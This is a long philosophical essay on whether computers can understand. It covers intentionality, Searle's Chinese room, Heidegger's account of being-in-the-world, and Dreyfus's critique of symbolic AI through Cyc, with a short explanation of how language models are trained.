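# Are computers in the world? Intentionality, the Chinese room and Heidegger in the case against machine understanding

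## Intentionality, understanding and simulation

The case against machine understanding is a family of philosophical arguments that a computer, however well it performs, does not grasp what it is dealing with. The best known dates from 1980, when the American philosopher John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Others go back to the 1960s and draw on German philosophy of the 1920s. The people who made these arguments were thinking of much weaker computers than today's, and chatbots that converse fluently on almost any subject have reopened the question of whether they were right.

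Searle's example of something the man in the room would not know was the meaning of the Chinese word for "hamburger". *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes exchanges from 2024 in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, generated an explanation of the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", along with a claim that it understood English. A few minutes later, in response to questions about Searle's argument, it generated the contradictory claim that it lacked genuine comprehension. Both claims are weak evidence about whether ChatGPT understands, because it learned from human writing, which contains plenty of statements of each kind.

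People who agree about the transcript still disagree about whether anything in the machine knows what a hamburger is. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2024 that language models (the systems behind such chatbots) had learned to understand human language. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that they understand some of what they say the way people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions from the equations but without deeply grasping why the equations are what they are. David Leslie, who works on the ethics of AI, wrote in the same year that they lack the basic capacity for semantics, or meaning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote Leslie and reply that it is premature to dismiss the possibility.

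Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as what goes on inside the model. But much of it comes from people using the same word to ask different questions, and it helps to separate those questions before taking sides.

### Aboutness

A word, a belief or a picture can be about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) note in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

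The modern discussion of intentionality starts with Franz Brentano, who took the idea from medieval philosophy and made it central to his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he defines mental phenomena as those that contain an object within themselves, or have a "direction toward an object". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. Brentano thought that every mental phenomenon has this feature and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it.

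Brentano called this feature "intentional inexistence", a term that has caused confusion ever since because it can suggest either that the object exists *in* the mind or that it need not exist at all. Crane complains in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that analytic philosophers in particular have misread him. Scholars also dispute whether Brentano changed his mind between 1874 and an appendix he added in 1911, as Uriah Kriegel notes in *Brentano*, a PhilPapers guide to the literature.

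The appendix contains the clearest statement of a puzzle about nonexistence. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both must exist. But a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, and a child can want to meet Sherlock Holmes. Brentano concluded that thinking of something requires a thinker but no real object, and he wondered whether such thinking was a relation at all or only "quasi-relational".

A second puzzle is that thoughts can be wrong. Someone who bites into a soya patty and takes it for beef has a false thought about that patty. Smoke is a sign of fire in the sense that it comes from fire, but it cannot be wrong about the fire. This puzzle comes more from later writers than from Brentano. The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of meaning around the idea that nothing can represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it.

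Chatbots can output sentences about restaurants that do not exist, and false sentences about restaurants that do. It is less clear whether the chatbot has then made an error about restaurants or has only produced marks that readers count as an error.

### Whose meaning is it?

A blue line on a map is about a river because mapmakers and map readers use it that way. Without people and their conventions, the line would be only ink. Philosophers say the line has derived intentionality, while a hiker's belief that the river lies to the north has original intentionality, because nobody has to interpret the belief for it to be about the river.

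In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) classes computers with maps. Whatever aboutness a computer appears to have belongs, in his view, to its programmers and users. He thinks people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes, so it comes naturally to attribute some human aboutness to them.

A thermometer is a harder case. The numerals on its scale have their meaning by convention, like the blue line, but the height of the mercury varies with the temperature whether or not anyone reads it. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that the column, though purely physical, has a modest degree of intentionality because it carries information about the temperature. This still falls well short of belief. If a law of nature ties temperature to air pressure, the column carries information about both, whereas a person can think about the temperature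 without thinking about pressure. It is also hard to see how the column could be wrong. When the mercury sticks, it stops carrying information about the temperature, and it seems that only someone with an interest in the temperature could call the result a false reading.

Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He argues that human intentionality is a product of natural selection, so all intentionality is derived. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. If Dennett is right, having only derived meanings either doesn't count against a computer's understanding or counts equally against a person's.

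### Four questions about a machine

The hamburger case runs together four questions. Can the machine behave intelligently? Do its states mean anything? Does it understand? Is it conscious?

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed in 1950 to settle the matter by behaviour: a computer that can pass for a human in a typed conversation should count as intelligent. He had also, two years earlier, described a case in which behaviour leaves understanding open. It was a chess program in the form of plain instructions for a human to carry out with pencil and paper. The operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. Observers at a board elsewhere could see good play while the operator understood none of it. (Whether operator and instructions *together* understand chess is a fair question, and Searle's critics have pressed it.)

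Meaning can also exist without understanding. A photograph of Turing is about Turing, even if the viewer mistakes him for someone else, but nobody thinks the photograph understands anything. So showing that some state inside a language model stands for hamburgers would not be enough to show that the model understands what hamburgers are.

How much more is needed depends on what understanding is, and there is no agreed definition. Roger Schank, whose story-reading programs at Yale provoked Searle's argument, took it to mean building a linked causal chain that represents what took place in a story. His program may well have done that. Searle meant what an English speaker who knows no Chinese has when reading a story in English and lacks when reading one in Chinese. A 2026 framework by Huili Chen and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann summarise, distinguishes accounts that treat understanding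 as an ability, shown by good enough performance, from accounts that require a satisfactory internal model of the subject. A machine could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

Keller and Eisenmann add that critics too often treat cognition as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he claimed that a program alone gives a computer no understanding at all, however well the computer performs.

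Consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature in question, is separable from intentionality and understanding in both directions. Searle's own example of a conscious state that is about nothing is undirected anxiety, though other philosophers think that all experience is about something. A robot might have roughly the experience of a dog without understanding English. Conversely, someone could hold that running a program produces understanding of language without any experience. Searle came to reject this last combination because he thought that original intentionality has to be at least potentially conscious, and by 2010 he was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his argument points out that the 1980 version does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness. An answer about understanding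 bears on consciousness only given a premise that connects them, and that premise needs its own defence.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle's 1980 paper also introduced the names *weak AI* and *strong AI*. Weak AI treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing precise hypotheses about the mind, and Searle did not object to it. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that the program explains how people do so. The term in this sense does not refer to how capable a system is. Even a clumsy program might understand if strong AI were true, and a superhuman system would not understand just by running its program if it were false.

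Strong AI is based on a broader theory of mind, functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A doorstop, for example, is anything that holds a door open, whether it is a rubber wedge or a brick. Similarly, pain might be the state that bodily damage typically causes and that the creature tries to get rid of. This definition doesn't require neurons, so an extraterrestrial with a very different body could be in pain. According to the computational version of functionalism, the important roles are roles in processing information. If that is right, there seems to be no reason in principle why a computer could not fill them.

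Searle objects that this confuses a simulation with the real thing. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He does allow that artificial minds are possible. In his view human beings are machines, and an artefact that reproduced the relevant causal powers of the brain would think, perhaps using a different chemistry.

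The storm example is persuasive, but other cases are harder to dismiss as mere simulation. An artificial heart does pump blood. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 gets 12, and it is hard to say what more a "real" addition would involve. David Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is an instance of it when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised, whatever they are made of. Addition seems to pass this test, though wetness does not, and functionalists expect understanding to pass as well.

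Even addition is open to dispute. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not add; people add, using the machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, weak AI likewise implies that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. The reasoning is that nothing in a computer that prints "4" after "2 plus 2" takes "4" to mean the number four. Much depends on what adding includes. The simulated calculator does add if adding is the orderly transformation of numerals. But if adding requires thinking about numbers, the example assumes what is in dispute, and the question of original intentionality arises again for arithmetic.

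### What the machines do

The arguments had particular machines as their targets, and the differences between those machines matter.

Schank's program was a *symbolic program*. Its programmers wrote by hand a "script" of the sort of thing people know about restaurants: customers order, the food comes, they eat, they pay and perhaps leave a tip. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate it. To answer that question, the program matches the symbols for the story against the symbols in the script and prints the answer that people would give. If the programmers replaced the symbol HAMBURGER everywhere with X47, the matching would go exactly as before. This is what philosophers mean when they say that the program works on syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them)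 and not on semantics (what the symbols mean).

A *neural network* consists of many simple units rather than such a list of facts and rules. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a fixed function: $y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. To make a network that recognises hamburgers in photographs, engineers feed it the brightness values of many labelled photographs and measure how far its output is from the right label. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody decides what any given unit stands for, and often nobody can tell afterwards. An ordinary computer can still carry out every step as arithmetic, which is why Searle believed his argument covered networks too.

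A *language model* is a large neural network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. Layers of a mechanism called attention then modify each vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

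Training consists mostly of guessing the next token in enormous quantities of text. The penalty for each guess is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one hundredth. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer, and, in many recent models, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many current models also take in images and sound, which software converts into tokens as well. A chatbot that explains what a hamburger is has been trained on a vast amount of human writing about hamburgers, and possibly some pictures. No programmer has written a hamburger script for it, and it has never eaten a hamburger.

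There are three arguments against machine understanding. Searle argues that handling symbols by their shape, however elaborately, never amounts to grasping what they mean. A second argument is that a symbol cannot refer to hamburgers unless it is grounded, that is, connected to actual hamburgers and not just to other symbols. Hubert Dreyfus made the third against the symbolic programs of the 1960s and 1970s, arguing that intelligence requires a world in which things already matter to whoever is acting in it. He took this idea from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), a book about human existence.

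## Heidegger on being in a world, 1927–1930

In *Being and Time* (1927; English translation 1962), Heidegger asks what it means for anything to be. He approaches the question through the one kind of entity that already has a rough grasp of the answer in daily life. He calls it *Dasein*, an everyday German word for existence that literally means "being-there". Most commentators take Dasein to be the sort of entity that human beings are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2011), though the term does not refer to a biological species. Haugeland took it to be a way of life that the members of a community share, much as they share a language.

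### A mind with an outside

On a view that goes back at least to Descartes, a carpenter looking at a hammer is directly aware only of an idea in her mind, and she believes that something outside her mind corresponds to it. A sceptic can then ask how she could ever check that belief, since looking again only gives her another idea.

Heidegger thought this problem came from the picture of the mind, not from the carpenter's situation. Philosophers who place knowledge in an "inner sphere" must explain how it gets out, and he complains that they never explain what being "inside" means. In his view, people are outside among things from the start. Someone who perceives a hammer does not return with her "booty to the 'cabinet' of consciousness", and if she thinks about the hammer later, she is thinking about the hammer itself, not a stored copy. Cerbone's *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World* (2026)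 treats scepticism as one of the traditional problems that look different once we accept this view.

Heidegger's nearest target was Edmund Husserl, who had studied with Brentano and who took Heidegger on as his assistant in 1919. Husserl wanted philosophers to set theories aside and describe how consciousness is directed at its objects. He did not think that the mind looks at inner pictures, so the image of the cabinet does not fit his view. Heidegger objected that Husserl began too late. In 1919 Heidegger was already arguing that the things supposedly "given" to consciousness were themselves a product of theory. By 1927 he held that a person can be conscious of an object only because she is already involved in a world, and he called this prior involvement *being-in-the-world*. Philosophers still disagree about whether the dependence runs in that direction. Kinkaid (2026), in *Heidegger's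 Phenomenology*, critically examines the claim that Husserl's forms of conscious intentionality are derivative.

### The workshop

A carpenter is in her workshop in two senses. Her body takes up space between its walls, as water does in a glass or a coat in a cupboard. She is also in it the way people are in politics or in business, because she knows her way around and has things to do there. This involvement is what Heidegger means by "being-in". Pieces of furniture can't have it, however close together they stand. He says that a chair never touches a wall, even if the gap between them is zero, because the wall is nothing *to* the chair. A person who neglects a job or takes a rest from it is still involved in this sense, whereas a stone that lies still is not resting from anything.

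While the hammering goes well, a carpenter thinks about the roof and pays little attention to the hammer. Heidegger calls the hammer in use *ready-to-hand*. If she puts it down and inspects it as an object with a certain weight and length, she encounters it as *present-at-hand*. She can learn facts about it that way, but he thinks no amount of looking would show her what it is to be a hammer. Her hammering also doesn't need a theory to guide it, because skilled use has "its own kind of sight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer *Martin Heidegger* describes him as an ontological pluralist, and he does insist that readiness-to-hand is a way for things to *be*, not a subjective colouring that people give to neutral objects.

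Strictly speaking, he adds, there is no such thing as *an* equipment. A pen is a pen only along with ink, paper, a desk and a room to write in. A shoe involves leather, the animals the leather came from and the person who will wear the shoe, and a covered railway platform has a roof because of bad weather. Heidegger calls this web of connections a referential totality, or referential whole.

For Heidegger, a tool's purpose leads to further purposes. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for making something fast, and that is for protection against the weather, which gives somebody shelter. The series ends there because shelter is part of a possible way for someone to live, not a tool for some further job. On this account, without anyone who could live in a house, the wood and steel would still exist but would not be a hammer.

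People rarely notice the web until a tool is damaged or missing, or something else is in the way. When the head flies off the hammer, the carpenter notices what it was for, along with the nails, the half-finished roof and the rest of the workshop. She knew all this before but had no reason to attend to it. Even now she sees a hammer that needs mending rather than a bare object.

Heidegger treats signs as equipment too. Some cars in the 1920s had a movable red arrow that showed which way the driver was about to turn. A pedestrian understands the arrow by waiting or stepping aside, not by staring at it or looking along it to see what it points at. On this view, knowing what such a sign means is partly knowing how to get about in traffic.

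### Can meaning come last?

Heidegger rejects the idea that we can explain a hammer by starting with an object of a certain mass and shape and then adding that it is useful for driving nails. He considers this idea as a repair to Descartes, who held that the real properties of material things are the ones mathematics can capture. Descartes even explained hardness as one body not giving way when another moves against it. Heidegger replies that two bodies moving at different speeds contain nothing that feels hard to anyone, and that hardness shows itself only to Dasein, "or at least something living".

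Heidegger argues that if usefulness is added to a hammer's description afterwards, it becomes just another property, a "value" attached to what is still a bare object. Whoever adds it must also already know what hammers are for, or she would not know which values to add. He therefore denies that people first perceive a bare thing and then give it a meaning. They see a door or a bridge, and it takes a special effort to see only shapes and colours. Similarly, a farmer perceives the south wind as a sign of rain from the outset, rather than first perceiving a flow of air from a certain direction and then interpreting it.

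This is convincing as a description of experience but much weaker as a claim about what anyone could build. The order in which a carpenter makes sense of things may differ from the order of the causes that enable her to do so. She sees a hammer, even though light reaches her eyes without labels and no single nerve cell in her brain has anything to do with carpentry. Somehow a meaningful world depends on processes that are not themselves meaningful. Heidegger grants something close to this, at least provisionally, when he writes that there is anything ready-to-hand only "by reason of something present-at-hand". His argument does count against the method of writing down neutral facts and attaching uses to them one by one, which Dreyfus later accused computer scientists of attempting.

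### Mood and care

The chain of purposes connects the hammer to the roof, but it doesn't explain why a leaking roof should bother anybody. Heidegger explains this through mood. He holds that people are always in some mood, even when they feel flat and seem to have none, and that they get out of one mood only through another. Fear is how a frightened person encounters a dog as a threat, not a private feeling she adds after observing it.

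He goes further and claims that mood makes it possible to direct oneself towards anything at all. Brentano had treated directedness as the foundation of the mind, but Heidegger argues that it depends on things mattering. His evidence is again descriptive. It shows that moods pervade human attention, but not that a mood is necessary for anything to be directed at an object.

Heidegger calls the structure that unites all this *care*. People find themselves in a situation they did not choose, they press ahead into possibilities (usually without a plan), and they are busy with the things around them. Care in this sense means that Dasein's own existence is at issue for it, so even someone with no worries has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Mulhall, explains that a person who unthinkingly continues along an existing path has still in a sense chosen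 it, since within limits she could have taken another.

### Stones, beetles and computers

In lectures from 1929–30, Heidegger examined the notion of a world by comparison. He said that the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and the human being is world-forming.

Heidegger's example in *o animal é pobre de mundo*, a Portuguese translation of part of the lectures, is a beetle on a stem. For the beetle, the stem is only a beetle-path along which it looks for food, not a stem or part of the hay that a farmer will feed to his cow. Unlike a stone, the beetle has definite relations to its food, its enemies and its mates, but it lacks access to these things *as* the things they are. In *The Thematic Exposition of the Problem of World*, a chapter of the same lectures, Heidegger makes this "as" part of what it is to have a world.

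He also retold an experiment in which a bee sucking honey from a dish has its abdomen cut away and goes on drinking while the honey runs out behind. Heidegger concluded that the bee does not register that there is too much honey, or even that part of its body is gone. The experiment may show how rigidly a bee feeds, but it can hardly show what is true of dogs or apes. Jacques Derrida was one of many who objected to measuring all animals by a human standard. Heidegger himself wavered. In 1936 he said that plants and animals have no world at all, and in private notebooks he later judged the original formula inadequate.

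To decide whether a computer belongs with the stone, one has to look at the machine itself and not just at its usefulness to somebody else. In another lecture course of the period Heidegger said that a useful item such as a chair has no world, which would put a computer with the stone, but a farmer's horse is useful too. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger when the battery runs low behaves a little like the beetle. A defender of Heidegger would answer that nothing is at stake for the robot, because it can sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and start again, while a starving beetle dies.

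Chatbots fit the comparison even less well. They lack even the beetle's relations to food and enemies, yet they generate fluent sentences about hammers as hammers. Heidegger could say that the "as" in these sentences comes from the people who wrote the training text. That reply would repeat the distinction between original and derived intentionality and need the same defence.

### The skilled body

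*Being and Time* contains little about the carpenter's hands. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made the body central. Wrathall's *Martin Heidegger* lists his phenomenology of perception among the movements that Heidegger influenced. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty described typists who can find the letters with their fingers but can't say where they are on the keyboard, and an organist who can perform on an unfamiliar instrument after only an hour's practice. An hour is too short to memorise the position of every stop and pedal. Merleau-Ponty thought the organist settles into the organ much as one gets used to a house. Similarly, a blind man stops feeling his cane as an object in his palm and feels the pavement with it.

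Merleau-Ponty also relied on the case of Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury who could scratch a mosquito bite at once but struggled to point to the same spot when a doctor asked. Merleau-Ponty took this to show that grasping a place with the body differs from knowing its location as a fact. Neuropsychologists have since doubted the original reports on Schneider, but Merleau-Ponty's examples of the typist and the organist don't depend on that case.

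If Merleau-Ponty is right, a body does more than supply the mind with data. What is within reach, too heavy or just the right height depends on a person's particular body and skills, and so the carpenter's world depends on them too. This doesn't rule out a computer having such skills. Although the typist can't *state* where the letters are, something in her nervous system may keep track of them, and a machine might do the same.

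### What an argument about machines would need

Heidegger reached the debate about AI mainly through Dreyfus, whose reading puts skilled everyday coping first. Other scholars think this makes Heidegger too much of a philosopher of practice. Dreyfus's commentary concentrates on the first half of *Being and Time* and leaves most of the second, on death, conscience and time, to an appendix. Heidegger wrote that his reason for choosing the word "concern" was not that people are mostly practical, and that looking is as basic a form of concern as acting. But he also described detached observation as what remains when people hold back from making and using things. Dreyfus was aware of the danger of overemphasizing practice. In a passage from his commentary, reposted as *from hubert dreyfus being in world* (2016), he says that Heidegger does not simply want to privilege the practical and is looking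 for a more fundamental involvement with things.

How one reads Heidegger affects what would count as a machine with a world. If being in a world is mainly skilled coping, then a robot that coped well enough would be a serious candidate. Thomas Sheehan instead emphasizes an openness that lets people take things *as* something, and Mulhall emphasizes having a life to lead. A robot could be very skilled with a hammer without having either of these.

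On any of these readings, Heidegger describes human existence but doesn't prove that nothing else could share it, or that understanding requires it. He presents the structures he finds as necessary, but what is necessary for Dasein need not be necessary for everything that can understand. Even a perfect account of how birds fly would not show that flight requires feathers. Someone who wants to conclude that computers understand nothing has to explain why understanding requires a world in which things matter. They also have to show that the computer in question has no such world. Pointing out that it isn't human is not enough, because Heidegger did not define Dasein by its biology.

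The argument also depends on what a machine without a world is supposed to be unable to *do*. One could hold that it might talk and build houses flawlessly while nothing mattered to it. That position resembles Searle's, and no performance could refute it. Or one could predict that such a machine will be unable to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and will fail at tasks any child can manage. This prediction goes beyond anything in *Being and Time*, but it is testable on actual machines, and Dreyfus rested his case on it.

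## Dreyfus against symbolic AI, 1965–1979

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the text, in which his evidence includes a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers and one that composed music. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, a computer would prove an important new theorem, critics would find aesthetic value in music written by a computer, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Asked about the predictions four decades later, Simon replied in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998) that they had nothing to do with the Turing test.

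Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had seen that the strings of bits in a computer can stand for anything, not only numbers, and that a program can supply rules for turning some symbols into others. They thought that the brain, at a suitable level of description, does the same. Newell and Simon (1976) later called this the physical symbol system hypothesis, according to which such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Dreyfus and Dreyfus, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*). "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to be intelligent. Research based on this idea became known as symbolic AI.

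### From a RAND report to a book

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made his subject obsolete. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), he discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, and RAND hired him to assess its work on AI. Newell and Simon objected strongly to his assessment, but RAND released it as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

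Dreyfus compared the researchers' promises with their results. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The designer of a program that proved theorems in school geometry had expected machines to be proving interesting results in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, and by then one of its pioneers called the outlook grim. In each area Dreyfus found quick success followed by a stall. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon, and to the alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then tried for centuries to make gold without success.

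Dreyfus also offered a diagnosis, using a transcript that Simon had published. In it, a chess player thinking aloud says he notices an undefended rook, and only then starts to work through possible moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions per move, so he can hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without him explicitly considering any of them, and he called this *fringe consciousness*.

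People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell and Simon's planning program for logic problems ignored inessential steps, but the programmers had sorted the twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it ran, so Dreyfus concluded that the programmers had supplied the insight. Finally, people cope with ambiguity by making words only as precise as the occasion requires. For example, "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and something else to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

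Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, published in 1972. In it he asked why researchers stayed so confident when the results were so poor, and traced their optimism to four assumptions.

### Four assumptions

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches. Dreyfus replied that physiologists had already found graded, continuous activity at the junctions between neurons. This reply is weak because he had conceded in 1965 that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical process that equations describe. His only objection then was that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving them would take far too long.

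According to the psychological assumption, people think by applying rules to symbols, consciously or not. Newell and Simon tested this by comparing what people said while solving logic problems with the steps of a program, the General Problem Solver. In one comparison they counted five discrepancies. In one of these, the subject went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. In another, he dealt with two forms of a rule together, while the program took them one at a time. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have followed the program's steps covertly. Dreyfus objected that only someone who already believed the theory would count unreported steps as evidence for it. A chemical solution reaches equilibrium without solving the equations that describe it, and he saw no reason to assume that people follow the rules that describe their thinking.

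A programmer can give all this up and still hold the epistemological assumption that someone can write down whatever people know as context-free rules, and that a machine following those rules will behave intelligently. Brey points out that every form of symbolic AI needed this assumption. Dreyfus accepted that rules might describe some intelligent behaviour, but denied that they could reproduce it.

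The ontological assumption is that the world, as far as anyone can know it, consists of separate facts, each independent of the others. In reply, Dreyfus drew on Heidegger's example of a workshop, where each tool is what it is only in relation to other things. He made a similar argument about chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, how far the game has gone and who has the initiative, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He thought a program with sufficiently refined definitions would therefore get stuck in a loop. But a program can start from rough estimates and revise them until they settle, so circular definitions needn't stop it.

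### Rules that need rules

Dreyfus's main argument against the epistemological assumption is a regress, which Brey illustrates with the word "hot". Suppose a program has one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means spicy. It needs a third rule to choose between them, perhaps that "hot" means spicy if the text has just mentioned a peppery dish. But someone who complains that a Mexican stew is too hot to eat *yet* is talking about its temperature. So the third rule needs another to say when it applies, and that one will have exceptions too.

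A computer doesn't need a rule for applying its instructions, because its circuits carry them out. The regress stops there, so the argument works better as a dilemma. If the circuits apply a rule whenever symbols of a certain shape turn up, they will apply it wrongly in situations that its author did not foresee. If something else has to judge whether the rule suits the situation, the programmer still has to explain how that judgement works.

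People apparently escape the dilemma. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Dreyfus held that explanations of how to follow a rule eventually run out, and that people then go on as their shared form of life has taught them. The philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1973. He accepted that such facts about human life exist but saw no reason why they should be inexplicable. If someone could explain them, he asked, why couldn't a programmer build some version of them into a machine? Dreyfus had shown at most that the regress doesn't end with another rule of the same kind.

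### Jack's kite

Dreyfus's other central argument is about relevance. People betting on a horse usually look at its age, its jockey and its past performance. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a program that checks every such possibility will never finish, while one that rules them out in advance will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. Philosophers often call this the frame problem, although that name originally referred to a narrower difficulty in logic.

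The same thing happens in a children's story that researchers at MIT used in the 1970s. Two girls go shopping for Jack's birthday. One picks a kite, and the other tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. Any child knows that "it" refers to the new kite. To work this out, a program needs the information that people give presents on birthdays, that presents should please the person who gets them, and that shops accept returns. It also needs something like the rule that people who have a kite don't want another.

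That rule doesn't hold for marbles or money, so the program needs information about which things people like to have more of. Jack might want a second kite if he has broken the first, or if his sister would like to fly one with him. He might not want even a first kite if his arm is in plaster, though he would still be glad of a comic. Each of these facts is easy to write down, but nobody can list them all beforehand, and a program that had the whole list would still need to find the few that matter in a given case.

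A programmer cannot write rules for every combination of facts, since just fifty facts that may or may not hold have $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a million billion. The programmer can avoid needing them all if most facts have their effects independently of the rest, but supposing that they do is close to making the ontological assumption again.

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, had a good reply to part of this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one at a time. Programmers had much faster methods, and a program with an index can go straight to its facts about kites. Still, an index helps only if somebody has filed the fact in the right place, and few people would think to file a fact about goldenrod under horse racing.

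### Blocks, frames and scripts

One way to make it easier for a program to judge what is relevant is to give it a world in which almost everything is. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks around a simulated table in response to typed English. The program could work out which block "it" referred to and answer questions about why it had moved something. Many researchers hoped to extend and combine such *micro-worlds* until they covered ordinary life.

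In the 1979 second edition of his book, Dreyfus argued that a micro-world is not a small piece of the human world. The world of business or the theatre is part of ordinary life, and people understand it by drawing on the rest of what they know. SHRDLU's blocks world was not part of a larger world that the program could draw on in this way. Simon had observed that, to decide whether it owned a block, SHRDLU checked only whether the block was labelled "owned". He suggested adding other tests, such as whether there was a receipt. Dreyfus thought that such additions would never end, because owning something involves buying, lending, stealing and much else that people do.

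Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory, proposed in 1974 to store knowledge in larger units called *frames*. A frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the present, the games and the cake, and default values, so a program can assume there is a cake unless the story indicates otherwise. Dreyfus saw that frames improved on isolated facts. He compared them to Husserl's account of the expectations people bring to what they perceive, and noted that Husserl had come to regard spelling out those expectations as an infinite task.

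A program must also choose the right frame. It must recognise that it is dealing with a party before it can use the party frame, and must notice when the party has turned into a quarrel. Even a frame for a chair is hard to fill in, because no set of shapes covers dentist's chairs, deckchairs and beanbags. They are all for sitting on, but what people can sit on depends on their bodies. Dreyfus remarked that if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, our chairs would be no good for sitting.

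Roger Schank's restaurant script was open to the same kind of objection. A program using it could infer that the customer ate the hamburger, but Dreyfus asked whether the program could also tell that the waitress was wearing clothes, or that the customer ate with his mouth and not his ear. A programmer could easily add either fact after hearing the question, but hardly anyone would have thought to add it before.

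### Cyc

Douglas Lenat accepted that a program needs an enormous number of such facts, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a ten-year project to encode what everybody knows and encyclopedias leave out. One of his examples was that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. In a television series in the early 1990s, Lenat gave the project a 60 per cent chance of success.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the retitled third edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) predicted that Lenat's Cyc project would fail. He argued that programs with more facts take longer to find the relevant ones, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find it easier to think of what matters. Lenat proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that this would give the program more facts to sort through and could make the problem worse.

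Dreyfus again used the example of a gift. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had described a society in which anyone who receives a gift must give something back, but not at once and not the same thing, because an immediate, identical return amounts to a refusal. People who grow up there sense the right moment without looking it up, and a highly skilled giver can invent a new kind of gift that others recognise as exactly right. Dreyfus doubted that a list of facts about gifts could ever supply this skill.

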